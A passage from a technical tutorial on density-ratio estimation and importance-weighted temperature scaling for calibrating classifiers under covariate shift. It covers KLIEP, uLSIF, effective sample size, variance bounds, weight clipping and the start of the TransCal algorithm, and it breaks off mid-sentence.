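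The fourth power describes the worst case, in which all the errors fall on inputs with weights near $U$. Such inputs are rare in the source because the true weights average 1, so at most one source input in $U$ can have a weight of $U$. If small errors of equal size occur everywhere, the multiplier is the average of $(1+w)^4$ over the source, which is about 127 instead of 625 in the easy/hard example. Even then, an error of 0.04 in the outputs becomes a root mean squared error of about 0.45 in weights that average 1.

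### Fitting the weights directly

Other methods do without a classifier and fit the weights themselves. Kernel mean matching starts from the fact that the true weights satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_p[w(x)\,\phi(x)] = \mathbb{E}_q[\phi(x)]$$

for any function $\phi$ of the input whose average exists. This is the importance-weighting identity applied to a quantity that needs no labels. In the easy/hard example, two functions are enough: the constant 1, and an indicator that equals 1 for hard inputs. They give the equations $0.8\,w_{\text{easy}} + 0.2\,w_{\text{hard}} = 1$ and $0.2\,w_{\text{hard}} = 0.8$, whose solution is 0.25 and 4. Kernel mean matching handles a very large family of functions at once by means of a kernel $K(x, x')$, which measures the similarity of two inputs. With $x_i$ for the source inputs and $x'_j$ for the target inputs, it chooses the weights that minimise

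$$\Bigl\| \frac1{n_p}\sum_i w_i\,K(\cdot, x_i) - \frac1{n_q}\sum_j K(\cdot, x'_j) \Bigr\|^2,$$

usually with limits on their size. The norm measures the largest gap between the weighted source average and the target average over functions of a fixed size in the family. The problem is quadratic and requires no model of either density. In its basic form, though, the method gives weights only for the source inputs in the sample, so a new source example means solving the problem again. The result also depends on the kernel, and the objective can't be compared across kernels to choose one.

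KLIEP, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, fits a function $\hat w(x)$ that can be applied to new inputs. It treats $\hat w(x)\,p(x)$ as an approximation to the target density and minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is $\mathbb{E}_q[\log w] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log \hat w]$. Only the second term depends on the estimate, so the objective is

$$\max_{\hat w \ge 0}\; \frac1{n_q}\sum_j \log \hat w(x'_j) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1{n_p}\sum_i \hat w(x_i) = 1.$$

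The constraint stops $\hat w$ from growing without limit and makes the weights average 1 on the fitting sample. The value of the objective on held-out target inputs can then be used to choose the kernel. The method requires iterative optimisation and is somewhat sensitive to outliers. Because the logarithm heavily penalises a weight near zero at any target input, a few unusual target inputs can skew the fit towards them.

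Least-squares fitting minimises the average squared error of the weights over the source. That sounds impossible when $w$ is unknown, but expanding the square gives

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_p\bigl[(\hat w - w)^2\bigr] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_p[\hat w^2] - \mathbb{E}_q[\hat w] + \text{constant},$$

because $\mathbb{E}_p[w \hat w] = \mathbb{E}_q[\hat w]$. Both remaining averages can be estimated from unlabelled inputs. If $\hat w$ is a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, the version known as uLSIF (unconstrained least-squares importance fitting) finds the minimum by solving one system of linear equations, which makes it fast. It gains this speed by dropping the requirement that weights be non-negative, so a user has to set any negative ones to zero, and nothing forces the average to be 1.

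Enabe and Provasi's reason to prefer this objective is that it limits the bias that wrong weights cause in a weighted loss. That bias is at most the root mean squared error of the weights times the root mean square of the loss, and least squares minimises the first of these factors. If the chosen family of functions doesn't contain the true ratio, the method selects the member with the smallest root mean squared error, given enough data.

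The log loss used to train a domain classifier puts less emphasis on large weights than least squares does. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (Xu, Yu and Huang, 2025) writes both objectives as Bregman divergences, a family of measures of the difference between two numbers. The least-squares formula penalizes halving a weight of 99 about 9,800 times as much as halving a weight of 1, while the logistic formula penalizes it only about 2.6 times as much. Least squares therefore concentrates on the large weights, which matter most to a weighted loss but must be learned from very few source inputs. The logistic objective is less sensitive to those few inputs, but it can leave large errors in their weights.

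### Relative ratios and intermediate distributions

Very large ratios are difficult for all these methods. One remedy is to estimate a different ratio, with a mixture of both domains in the denominator. For a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the relative density ratio is

$$w_\alpha(x) = \frac{q(x)}{(1-\alpha)\,p(x) + \alpha\,q(x)} = \frac{w(x)}{1-\alpha+\alpha\,w(x)}.$$

The relative density ratio can't exceed $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, weights of 0.25 and 4 become 0.4 and 1.6, and a weight of a million becomes slightly less than 2. This flatter function is easier to estimate, but weighting the source by it no longer reproduces the target distribution. In the easy/hard example, the relative weights give the 80 easy examples the same total weight as the 20 hard ones. The fitted accuracy is therefore 0.75, which makes the model overconfident by nine percentage points on the target.

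One can also estimate the relative ratio first and then convert it back with $w = (1-\alpha)\,w_\alpha/(1-\alpha\,w_\alpha)$. This removes the bias but brings back the original difficulty. For $\alpha = 0.5$, the relative ratio is $2(1-g)$, twice the ideal domain classifier's probability of "target", and converting it back gives the usual $(1-g)/g$, which magnifies small errors near $g = 0$ just as before.

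Telescoping instead divides a large ratio into several small ones. It places a chain of intermediate distributions $m_1, \dots, m_{K-1}$ between source and target and uses

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = \frac{m_1(x)}{p(x)}\cdot\frac{m_2(x)}{m_1(x)}\cdots\frac{q(x)}{m_{K-1}(x)}.$$

Each of the $K$ factors compares two similar distributions and has its own classifier. For an input with a weight of 1,024, a single domain classifier should return about 0.001, and an error of 0.001 would halve the weight. If the weight is instead split into ten factors of 2, each classifier should return one third, and an error of 0.001 in the same direction in all ten changes the product by only 4%. Larger errors still accumulate: if every factor is 5% too high, the product is 63% too high. The user must also train ten models and decide how to construct the intermediate distributions.

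Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, used telescoping to estimate density ratios as a baseline for their own method. Telescoping with ten steps, using linear combinations of source and target data as intermediate samples, helped on the more severe image shifts. It brought no benefit on a simple regression task with synthetic data, so they left it out there.

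### Inputs, features or scores

Every method requires choosing which representation of the input to give the estimator. The raw input retains all the information, and covariate shift is an assumption about the raw input. But an image has many thousands of pixel values, and source and target images usually differ in ways unrelated to the model's errors, such as camera type or file compression. A domain classifier that uses these differences can separate the two samples almost perfectly, which leaves nearly all source weights close to zero.

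A common compromise is to estimate the ratio from features of the network being recalibrated. Park and colleagues use the output of its second-to-last layer. Their algorithm fits a logistic regression to these features, which makes $\log w$ linear in them, though in their experiments they used a small network with one hidden layer instead. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* notes that the theory of classifier-based estimates typically depends on the assumed parametric form being correct.

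Correia and Louizos went further and used only the model's scores, which are one minus the probability it gives each class. They found the ratio difficult to learn from raw inputs in every case and had more success with scores. They don't report figures for that comparison, but they do report how well the score-based weights worked in conformal prediction, where the ranges should contain the true answer 90% of the time. They tested on ImageNet photographs with artificial corruptions and on iWildCam, a set of camera-trap photographs of wildlife. The last column of the table shows the better variant of their own method, which doesn't estimate a density ratio. It weights the source examples to minimise an upper bound on the coverage error, which it computes from the scores of unlabelled target inputs.

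| Data | No weights | Estimated density ratio | Weights from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 79.6% | 80.3% | 88.2% |
| ImageNet, mildest corruption | 78.7% | 84.0% | 94.8% |
| ImageNet, medium corruption | 58.7% | 71.7% | 93.5% |
| ImageNet, strongest corruption | 29.8% | 48.2% | 84.0% |

The density ratios helped on the corrupted images but closed less than half of the gap to 90% at every or nearly every level, and on iWildCam they had almost no effect. Poor estimates are one possible reason. For ImageNet, the estimator was a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and it learned from 300 target images.

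A second possible reason is that scores leave out information that more data can't restore. A ratio fitted on the scores $s$ converges to $q(s)/p(s)$, the average of the true weights over all source inputs with those scores. This ratio corrects for a change in how often each score vector occurs, but not for a change in how often the model is right at a given score vector. The second kind of change happens when hard inputs replace easy ones that get the same scores, which is why a ratio fitted on logits alone left the temperature at 1.21 in the easy/hard example.

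Score-based weights have a serious limitation for calibration. If the model is equally accurate at each score vector in both domains, a sufficiently flexible recalibration fitted on unweighted source data would already be correct on the target. The weights then help only because a single temperature can't be right at every score, so the best compromise depends on which scores are common. If accuracy at a given score does change between domains, that change is the main problem, and score-based weights don't correct it. Weights based on features seem better for fitting a temperature, provided there are enough inputs to estimate the ratio.

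### Ratios without an upper limit

Density ratios can be unbounded even when the inputs are bounded, and Park and colleagues' bound is then infinite. For example, if source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the target density is $-\log x$, then $w(x) = -\log x$, which grows without limit as $x$ approaches 0. Recent theory shows that estimation is still possible if very large weights are rare enough.

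Xu and colleagues show that neural networks fitted by least squares or logistic loss learn the ratio at nearly the best possible rate, assuming the tail of $w$ over the source is no heavier than that of an exponential distribution. This assumption is fairly restrictive. The earlier example of two Gaussians with means 0 and 1 doesn't meet it, because the weight $e^{x-1/2}$ is log-normal over the source, and a log-normal tail is heavier than an exponential one.

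*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* assumes only that the moment $\mathbb{E}_p[w^m]$ is finite for some $m$ above 2. The two Gaussians meet this condition for every $m$, but the theorems also assume a compact input space, which rules out the whole real line. The method estimates the relative ratio with a regularised form of kernel mean matching, caps the estimate, and converts it back to an ordinary ratio. It estimates the relative ratio first because the kernel method can represent only bounded functions. The cap keeps every final weight at or below a threshold $D$, which rises with the number of unlabelled inputs.

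The guarantees also depend on the smoothness of the relative ratio, measured by a number $\iota \ge \tfrac12$ that is larger for smoother functions. With $n$ unlabelled inputs from each domain, the root mean squared error of the relative ratio shrinks in proportion to $n^{-\iota/(2\iota+1)}$, which is the best possible rate. The guaranteed rate for the ordinary ratio, after some rearrangement, is

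$$n^{-\frac{\iota}{2\iota+1}\left(1-\frac4m\right)}.$$

At the lowest smoothness, $\iota = \tfrac12$, and with all moments finite, the rate is close to $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many inputs. If only moments up to $m = 8$ are finite, halving it takes 256 times as many. For $m \le 4$ the exponent is no longer negative, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the error shrinks, even though it is stated for all $m > 2$.

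The paper then uses the estimated weights in kernel regression. To be nearly as accurate as with known weights, at any smoothness of the regression function that the theory covers, the regression needs unlabelled samples that grow at least as fast as the labelled sample size raised to the power $1 + 1/(2\iota)$. At $\iota = \tfrac12$ the power is 2, so ten times as many labels require a hundred times as many unlabelled inputs. These rates don't give a sample size for calibration, because they leave out constants and a temperature is much simpler to fit than a regression function. They do suggest that there should be far more unlabelled data than labelled data, which is often feasible.

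Xu and colleagues question whether weights are necessary. If $w$ never exceeds $B$, a model's mean squared error on the target is at most $B$ times its error on the source, so if the source error approaches zero, the target error does too. They extend this argument to unbounded ratios with light tails, and in their simulations an unweighted model could outperform weighted ones that used the true ratio. The argument doesn't carry over to temperature scaling, however, because the source error may not approach zero as data accumulate. In the easy/hard example, the source temperature gives a confidence of 84% to inputs with accuracies of 90% and 60%, however many source labels there are.

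### Checking the estimated weights

Without the true ratio one can't measure the error of the weights, but one can detect some failures. The simplest check is again whether the weights average about 1, this time on held-out source inputs. Rescaling can make the average 1 but, as Enabe and Provasi point out, doesn't change the weights' relative sizes. Suppose an estimator gives easy inputs a weight of 0.75 and hard inputs a weight of 2. The average is 1, but hard inputs carry 40% of the total weight instead of 80%. The fitted accuracy is 0.78, and the model is overconfident by 12 percentage points on the target.

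A stronger check compares averages of other quantities. For any quantity computed from the input, the weighted average over the source should match the plain average over the target. For the bird app, this could be a photograph's brightness, the app's confidence, or whether the app labels the photograph a robin. Enabe and Provasi build such comparisons into the training of a density-ratio network. The network minimises the least-squares objective under the constraints that the weights average 1 and that a chosen set of averages match, with a penalty on large weights to protect the effective sample size. Matching the chosen averages guarantees a match only for linear combinations of those quantities, so they should be ones likely to be related to the model's errors.

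Like the average weight, these comparisons can't show whether the covariate shift assumption fails. Enabe and Provasi used their weights to compute an upper limit on a model's loss in the target domain. In one case in their tests on real tabular data, the limit held less often than guaranteed, which they attribute to label shift.

Repeating the estimation with different random seeds tests its stability. Park and colleagues did this ten times with the same data, for a classifier of handwritten digits (MNIST) applied to another set of handwritten digits (USPS) and photographs of house numbers (SVHN). Among the 15 source examples with the largest average weights, the weights varied greatly from run to run. The variation appeared to be larger for USPS, but the ECE on the target was more stable there, with a standard deviation of 1.45 percentage points against 5.60 for SVHN. According to Park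 and colleagues, the errors for USPS average out over many examples, whereas for SVHN most weights are near zero and the result depends on a few examples.

It makes sense to compare both the individual weights and the fitted temperatures across seeds. Runs that agree can still be wrong, because domain classifiers that take only the scores as input can all miss the same change in the model's accuracy.

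## Bias and variance of the weighted temperature

Correct weights alone don't guarantee a good temperature, because the fit also depends on which labelled source examples happen to be in the sample. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, of a short course on transfer learning, bound the target loss of a weighted fit by a sum of three terms. For a fitted temperature $\hat T$ and a loss $\ell_T$ between 0 and $C$, the bound is

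$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell_{\hat T}] \;\le\; \min_T \mathbb{E}_q[\ell_T] \;+\; \text{sampling error} \;+\; \frac{2C}{n}\sum_i \bigl|\hat w(x_i) - w(x_i)\bigr|.$$

The minimum is the loss at the oracle temperature. It is higher than the loss of the true probabilities whenever no single temperature fits every input, which is called misspecification. The sampling error comes from the variance of the fit and shrinks with more labelled source examples, but slowly if a few of them have most of the weight. The sum over $|\hat w - w|$ accounts for the bias from wrong weights, which more labels do not remove.

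In the easy/hard example, the true probabilities are 90% for easy inputs and 60% for hard ones. The table shows how much each source of error raises the target NLL above the NLL of these true probabilities.

| Source of error | Added target NLL |
|---|---|
| Misspecification: one confidence, 66%, for all inputs | 0.038 |
| Variance: 100 labelled source examples with correct weights | 0.018 |
| Bias: an overconfident domain classifier squares the weights | 0.006 |
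| Bias: no weights at all | 0.097 |

Weighting can remove most of the 0.097 but adds some variance. It can't reduce the 0.038, because that would require a recalibration method with more parameters than a temperature. ECE doesn't measure the misspecification at all in this example, because a confidence of 66% on inputs that the model gets right 66% of the time gives an ECE of zero.

### How errors in the weights reach the temperature

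The fitted temperature makes the weighted sum of $r_i = z_{i,y_i} - \bar z_i$ equal to zero, where $r_i$ is the difference between the true class's logit and its expected value. Let $v(x)$ be the variance of the logits when one draws a class from the scaled probabilities. In the easy/hard example it is $2^2 \times 0.66 \times 0.34 \approx 0.90$ for every input. To a first approximation, wrong weights move the inverse temperature by

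$$\frac{1}{T_{\hat w}} - \frac{1}{T_w} \;\approx\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_p[(\hat w - w)\,r]}{\mathbb{E}_q[v]},$$

with $r$ and $v$ evaluated at the correct temperature.

Errors in the weights therefore bias $T$ only to the extent that they correlate with errors in the model's confidence. If a domain classifier gives some inputs too much weight and others too little at random, the effects on $T$ average out. If it gives too little weight to the inputs on which the model is overconfident, the fitted temperature is too low. Even then the effect can be modest, which is an advantage of fitting only one number. For example, giving the hard inputs a weight of 3 instead of 4 moves the fitted accuracy from 66% to 67.5%.

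### The large-sample variance

With known weights and a large number $n$ of labelled source examples, the inverse temperature varies from sample to sample with variance

$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{1}{\hat T}\right) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}_p[w^2 r^2]}{\bigl(\mathbb{E}_q[v]\bigr)^2}.$$

This is the one-parameter case of a general formula, $H^{-1}GH^{-1}/n$, which *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang et al., 2023) credits to Shimodaira (2000). $H$ is the curvature of the target loss at its minimum, and $G$ is the average squared slope of the weighted loss. $G$ squares the weights, so one example with a weight of 10 contributes as much to the variance as a hundred similar examples with a weight of 1.

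In the easy/hard example the variance is about $3.9/n$. With 100 examples, the fitted confidence has a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points around the correct 66%. One standard deviation either way corresponds to temperatures of about 1.8 and 7, which is a wide range, but the effect on the probabilities is more modest. Fitting the temperature on 100 labelled target examples would reduce the standard deviation of the confidence to 4.7 points, and about 29 such examples would match the precision of the weighted fit.

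### Effective sample size

The effective sample size gives nearly the same answer from the weights alone:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If all weights are equal, $n_{\text{eff}} = n$. If $k$ examples share the weight equally and the rest have none, $n_{\text{eff}} = k$. For the 80 easy and 20 hard examples it is

$$\frac{(80\times 0.25 + 20\times 4)^2}{80\times 0.25^2 + 20\times 4^2} = \frac{10{,}000}{325} \approx 31.$$

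The small difference from 29 arises because the formula ignores the labels. Answers on the hard inputs, which carry most of the weight, are less predictable than answers on the target as a whole.

In large samples, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $n/\mathbb{E}_p[w^2]$, and since the true weights average 1, $\mathbb{E}_p[w^2]$ is one plus their variance. For two Gaussians one can calculate it exactly. If source inputs have mean 0 and target inputs have mean $m$, both with variance 1, then $w(x) = e^{mx - m^2/2}$ and

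$$\mathbb{E}_p[w^2] = e^{-m^2}\,\mathbb{E}_p[e^{2mx}] = e^{-m^2}\,e^{2m^2} = e^{m^2}.$$

So the effective sample size is about $n\,e^{-m^2}$. With 1,000 labelled examples, it is about 368 at $m = 1$, about 18 at $m = 2$, and less than one at $m = 3$.

A figure below one means that the sample probably doesn't contain the inputs it needs. At $m = 3$, half of the target lies above 3, but only one or two source examples in 1,000 do. The $n_{\text{eff}}$ computed from a real sample is always at least 1, and it is too optimistic when overlap is poor because the sample lacks these inputs. Even at $m = 2$, half of $\mathbb{E}_p[w^2]$ comes from inputs above 4, which make up about three in 100,000 source examples. A sample of 1,000 will usually contain none of them, so its computed $n_{\text{eff}}$ will usually be well above 18. A moderate computed value is therefore only weak evidence of good overlap,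 although a low one reliably indicates poor overlap.

The loss of effective sample size compounds with dimension. If an input's features are independent, its weight is the product of one weight per feature, and the average squared weight is the product of the average squared weights of the features. Suppose the target mean differs from the source mean by only half a standard deviation in each feature. The effective sample size of 1,000 examples is then 779 with one feature, 82 with ten, and about 7 with twenty.

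Features unrelated to the model's errors reduce the effective sample size as much as relevant ones. If only two of the twenty features affect how often the model is right, weights based on those two would correct the temperature equally well, and 1,000 examples would still have an effective sample size of 607. In general, dropping features can't raise $\mathbb{E}_p[w^2]$, because the weight for the remaining features is an average of the original weights, and the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. Pampari and Ermon give this as a reason to estimate weights from features that domain adaptation has made similar across domains. As before, the risk is that these features no longer distinguish easy inputs from hard ones.

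### A bound based on the Rényi divergence

The average squared weight has another name. The Rényi divergences are a family of measures of how much two distributions differ, and the one of order 2 is the logarithm of $\mathbb{E}_p[w^2]$. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) therefore write $d_2$ for $\mathbb{E}_p[w^2]$ in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, where they use it to bound the error of a weighted loss. Take one fixed model, a loss between 0 and 1, and known weights that never exceed $U$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

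$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell] \;\le\; \frac1n\sum_i w(x_i)\,\ell_i \;+\; \frac{2U\log(1/\delta)}{3n} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,d_2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Since $n/d_2$ is the large-sample effective sample size, the square-root term is the margin of error expected from that many ordinary examples. The largest weight appears only in the middle term, which shrinks faster than the square-root term as $n$ grows, so a very large density ratio does limited harm if it is rare enough to leave $d_2$ small.

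The bound is loose as a numerical guarantee. In the easy/hard example, with $\delta = 0.05$ and the share of wrong answers as the loss, the bound gives a margin of $0.08 + 0.44 = 0.52$ for 100 source examples, while a normal approximation gives about 0.18. With 10,000 source examples, the bound's margin falls to 0.045.

The bound for a fixed model does not directly cover a temperature chosen on the weighted examples. Cortes and colleagues allow for a choice among finitely many models by adding the logarithm of their number to $\log(1/\delta)$. For a grid of 1,000 temperatures, the margin is then 0.08 with 10,000 examples. With 100 examples it is above 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound also assumes that the weights are known, so it covers variance but not the bias from a poorly estimated density ratio. It applies to the Brier score of the predicted class but not to NLL, the loss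 that temperature scaling usually minimises, because NLL has no upper limit. Bounding a loss does not directly bound ECE or the distance from the oracle temperature.

Cortes and colleagues prove a similar result for ratios without an upper limit. It requires only a finite $d_2$, so it covers the two Gaussians above at any $m$. The guaranteed margin shrinks as $n^{-3/8}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes about 6.3 times as many examples instead of four times as many.

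If both distributions are Gaussian, $d_2$ is infinite when the source's standard deviation is at most about 0.71 times the target's. Cortes and colleagues give an example in which the source has standard deviation 1 and the target has standard deviation 10, both centred on zero. Weighting does poorly here even though the source inputs lie in the middle of the target. The weight of the most extreme of $n$ source examples grows roughly as $n^{0.99}$, almost as fast as the sample itself, so a few examples dominate at any sample size.

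They also ran an experiment on two-dimensional data, with source and target each a mixture of two Gaussians. When the source's standard deviation was 0.3 times the target's, the classifier trained with importance weights was wrong almost half the time, even with 5,000 training points. At 0.75 times, just above the threshold, learning succeeded fairly quickly.

### When weighting is unnecessary

Weighting increases variance, so it is worthwhile only if it removes enough bias. In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), Shimodaira showed that in large samples, the density ratio is the best weight if the model is misspecified, while equal weights are best if the model is correct.

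For temperature scaling, "correct" means that some temperature $T^*$ turns the logits into the true probabilities at every input. Feng and Tian argue that weights are then unnecessary. At any input, the expected NLL at another temperature $T$ exceeds the expected NLL at $T^*$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is never negative. So $T^*$ is the best temperature at each input, and therefore for every mix of inputs. The source, weighted and oracle temperatures all approach $T^*$ as data accumulate.

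The unweighted fit gets there with the least variance. When the scaled probabilities are correct, the average of $r^2$ at an input equals $v(x)$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_p[w^2 v]}{\bigl(\mathbb{E}_p[w\,v]\bigr)^2} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_p[v]}.$$

The left-hand side is $n$ times the variance of the weighted fit, and the right-hand side is the same quantity for the unweighted fit. If $v$ is the same at all inputs, weighting multiplies the variance by exactly $\mathbb{E}_p[w^2]$, so the weighted fit has the same variance as an unweighted fit on $n/\mathbb{E}_p[w^2]$ samples, the effective sample size.

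Shimodaira compared only different choices of weights. Ge and colleagues prove that for correct models satisfying certain regularity conditions, no method can improve on the unweighted fit by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even when the density ratio is unbounded. In their linear regression example, which has one input variable whose mean moves by $m$ standard deviations, the excess target loss of the unweighted fit is proportional to $(1 + m^2)/n$. The large-sample formula for the weighted fit replaces the factor $1 + m^2$ with $e^{m^2}(1 + 4m^2)/(1 + m^2)$. At $m = 2$ the factors are 5 for the unweighted fit and about 186 for the weighted fit.

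Ge and colleagues consider correct specification increasingly realistic, because modern models have enough parameters to represent almost any relation between inputs and labels. That may hold for training a whole network, but it doesn't hold for recalibration, which fits only one number. A temperature that is right at every input would also leave the model calibrated on the target. So if covariate shift holds and a temperature fitted on plenty of source data still fails on the target, the temperature must be misspecified. Ge and colleagues prove that in some misspecified cases the unweighted fit converges to the wrong answer while the weighted fit converges to the right one. The easy/hard example is one of these cases.

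Shimodaira found that for moderate sample sizes the best weights lie between uniform weights and the density ratio. The easy/hard example shows why the sample size matters. The fitted confidence is 18 points too high at the source temperature and right on average at the weighted temperature, where it varies more. By the large-sample formulas, the weighted fit has the smaller mean squared error once there are more than about 20 labelled source examples. If the model gets 85% of the hard inputs right instead of 60%, the weights and the effective sample size stay the same, but the confidence at the source temperature is only 3 points off, and the weighted fit has the smaller error only above about 350 examples. The density ratio alone therefore isn't enough to decide whether to use weighting, because the benefit also depends on how much the model's accuracy, at a given confidence, differs between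 the inputs that gain weight and those that lose it.

### Giving up some correctness for stability

Several simple changes to the weights reduce their variance. Pampari and Ermon list self-normalising, flattening and clipping.

Self-normalising divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, which makes estimates of accuracy or loss more stable. Suppose an unlucky sample of 100 source examples contains only 10 hard ones, and the model gets 6 of these and 81 of the 90 easy ones right. The weighted number of right answers is $81 \times 0.25 + 6 \times 4 = 44.25$. Dividing by 100 gives an accuracy of 44%, whereas dividing by the total weight, 62.5, gives 71%, much closer to the true 66%. Self-normalising also introduces a small bias, because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. Cortes and colleagues show that when $d_2$ is finite, the normalised and unnormalised weights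 are close to each other in large samples. They also show that normalising doesn't prevent one huge weight from dominating the rest. Normalising changes neither the fitted temperature nor the effective sample size, because the weights' relative sizes stay the same.

Clipping replaces every weight above a cap $\theta$ with $\theta$. Flattening raises every weight to a power $a$ between 0 and 1, so that $a = 1$ leaves the weights unchanged and $a = 0$ gives the source temperature. Both change the relative sizes of the weights, and therefore the temperature. Park and colleagues' bound adds one half to every weight, which has a similar effect.

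The table compares these options in the easy/hard example. The last three columns show the root mean squared error of the fitted confidence on the target, in percentage points, for different numbers of labelled source examples. These errors combine the bias with a large-sample approximation of the variance, so the figures for 30 examples are rough.

| Weights (easy, hard) | Fitted accuracy | $n_{\text{eff}}$ per 100 | Error, 30 examples | Error, 100 examples | Error, 1,000 examples |
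|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio (0.25, 4) | 66% | 31 | 16 | 8.9 | 2.8 |
| Clipped at 2 (0.25, 2) | 70% | 42 | 14 | 8.6 | 4.7 |
| One half added (0.75, 4.5) | 72% | 50 | 14 | 9.2 | 6.4 |
| Flattened, $a = 0.5$ (0.5, 2) | 75% | 64 | 14 | 10.8 | 9.2 |
| None (1, 1) | 84% | 100 | 19 | 18.4 | 18.0 |

With 30 examples, any of the compromises does slightly better than the true density ratio. With 100, clipping makes little difference, and with 1,000 the true ratio is clearly best. A fixed cap or power leaves a bias that more data can't remove, so either should weaken as the sample grows, as the cap does in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*.

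These calculations assume that the weights before clipping are correct. When a domain classifier has made a weight far too large, clipping it reduces bias as well as variance. Cortes and colleagues make the same distinction and expect clipping to help less when the large weights are correct. In their experiment, where the weights were known, clipping had no visible effect until the cap was low enough to affect the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made the classifier worse.

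As an alternative, they sorted the source examples by weight, divided them into equal-sized groups, and gave each example its group's average weight. A single group is equivalent to no weighting, while one example per group keeps the original weights. They chose the number of groups by cross-validation. When the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, learning converged faster than with the original weights. Averaging preserves each group's total weight, whereas a cap reduces the weight of the inputs that the source underrepresents.

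Any such correction requires a choice of strength. Shimodaira selects the weights with a variant of an information criterion, a score that estimates the expected target loss from the same labelled data. Wang and colleagues learn the power $a$ in their method TransCal and reduce the variance further with control variates. Without target labels, one must judge any such choice by another estimate based on weighted source examples, which has the same problem with large weights.

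### Known weights on CIFAR-10

Pampari and Ermon tested the weighting in a setting where the class proportions determine the weights, which removes the bias from wrong weights. They trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, to distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes, and mixed the classes in different proportions in source and target. In their first task the source ratio is 1:4 and the target ratio is 4:1, so images of one class get a weight of 4 and images of the other 0.25, the same values as in the easy/hard example. They fitted the temperature on 30% of the source data and averaged the results over ten random splits. The table gives the target ECE and the effective sample size implied by the class ratios.

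| Source ratio | Target ratio | $n_{\text{eff}}$ per 100 | No scaling | Source temperature | Weighted temperature | Fitted on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:4 | 4:1 | 31 | 0.134 | 0.124 | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| 2:5 | 3:4 | 91 | 0.019 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 5:1 | 1:3 | 29 | 0.142 | 0.144 | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| 2:3 | 5:1 | 56 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

In the two tasks where the source temperature fails badly, the weighted temperature closes at least 97% of the gap to the temperature fitted on target labels, even though the weights reduce the effective sample size by more than two thirds. The added variance does little harm because there are thousands of images and only one number to fit. The weights also helped Platt scaling in these two tasks. Without them, Platt scaling fitted on the source was worse than no recalibration, with an ECE of 0.163 in the first task and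 0.204 in the third. With weights, the ECE fell to 0.040 and 0.042.

Pampari and Ermon describe the set-up as covariate shift, but changing only the class ratios is label shift. The two are nearly the same when images are unambiguous, because an image then has the same label in both domains. They differ for ambiguous images. An image equally likely to belong to either class in the first task's source has a 94% chance of belonging to the favoured class in the target. The weights are still correct because they are based on each source example's label, but a domain classifier given only the image could not reproduce them for ambiguous images. The experiment therefore shows how well a temperature can do with ideal weights, but gives no evidence that one can estimate such weights from inputs.

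With the same set-up, they varied one condition at a time, always using temperature scaling. First they fixed the source ratio at 8:1 and moved the target ratio away from it. The gap between the source temperature and the temperature fitted on target labels widened, but the weighted temperature stayed as good as the one fitted on target labels. This is plausible because, at a target ratio of 1:8, the effective sample size would be about 14% of the actual one, so 2,000 labelled images would still be worth about 280. A shift between two classes can't shrink the effective sample size exponentially, as a shift in high-dimensional inputs can.

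When Pampari and Ermon instead reduced the number of labelled source examples, the weighted temperature eventually became worse than the source temperature, as expected from its larger variance. The other two temperatures could also get worse. They expect the sample size at which this happens to depend on the data set, for instance on the number of classes.

The last series of experiments added normally distributed noise to the correct weights. With enough noise, the weighted temperature was worse than no recalibration. Since this noise is unrelated to the model's errors, the first-order formula predicts little bias from it, so much of the damage probably comes from extra variance. Normal noise can also make a weight of 0.25 negative, although a density ratio is never negative. A real domain classifier's errors are more systematic, because similar inputs get similar errors. They are also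 more likely to correlate with the model's mistakes, and adding labelled source examples doesn't reduce the resulting bias.

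## TransCal: a learned exponent and control variates

Clipping, flattening and grouping all require choosing how strongly to reduce the large weights. TransCal (Wang et al., 2020) learns the strength of the flattening together with the temperature. It also tries to reduce the remaining variance with control variates, a technique from Monte Carlo simulation.

The paper is about networks that domain adaptation has made more accurate on the target but worse calibrated. The main test set is Office-Home, which has images in 65 categories and four styles: art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs. One network was adapted from art to clip art with CDAN, a method that trains the features so that a second network can't tell the domains apart. The adapted network was right on 49.4% of the clip art and had an ECE of 40.2%.

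### The algorithm

1. Split the labelled source data, with 80% for training and 20% for validation. Train a network on the training part and the unlabelled target inputs with any domain adaptation method.
2. Freeze the network and compute its features for the source training, source validation and target inputs.
3. Train a logistic regression to tell source training features from target features, after resampling the smaller set until both have the same size.
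4. Convert the output $g$ of this domain classifier into a weight $\hat w = (1-g)/g$ for each source validation example, and raise the weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.
5. For a candidate $T$ and $\lambda$, estimate the target ECE from the weighted validation examples and adjust the estimate with two control variates.
6. Search for the pair of $T$ and $\lambda$ with the smallest adjusted estimate.
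7. Divide the target logits by that $T$.

Before the adjustments, the estimate in step 5 is

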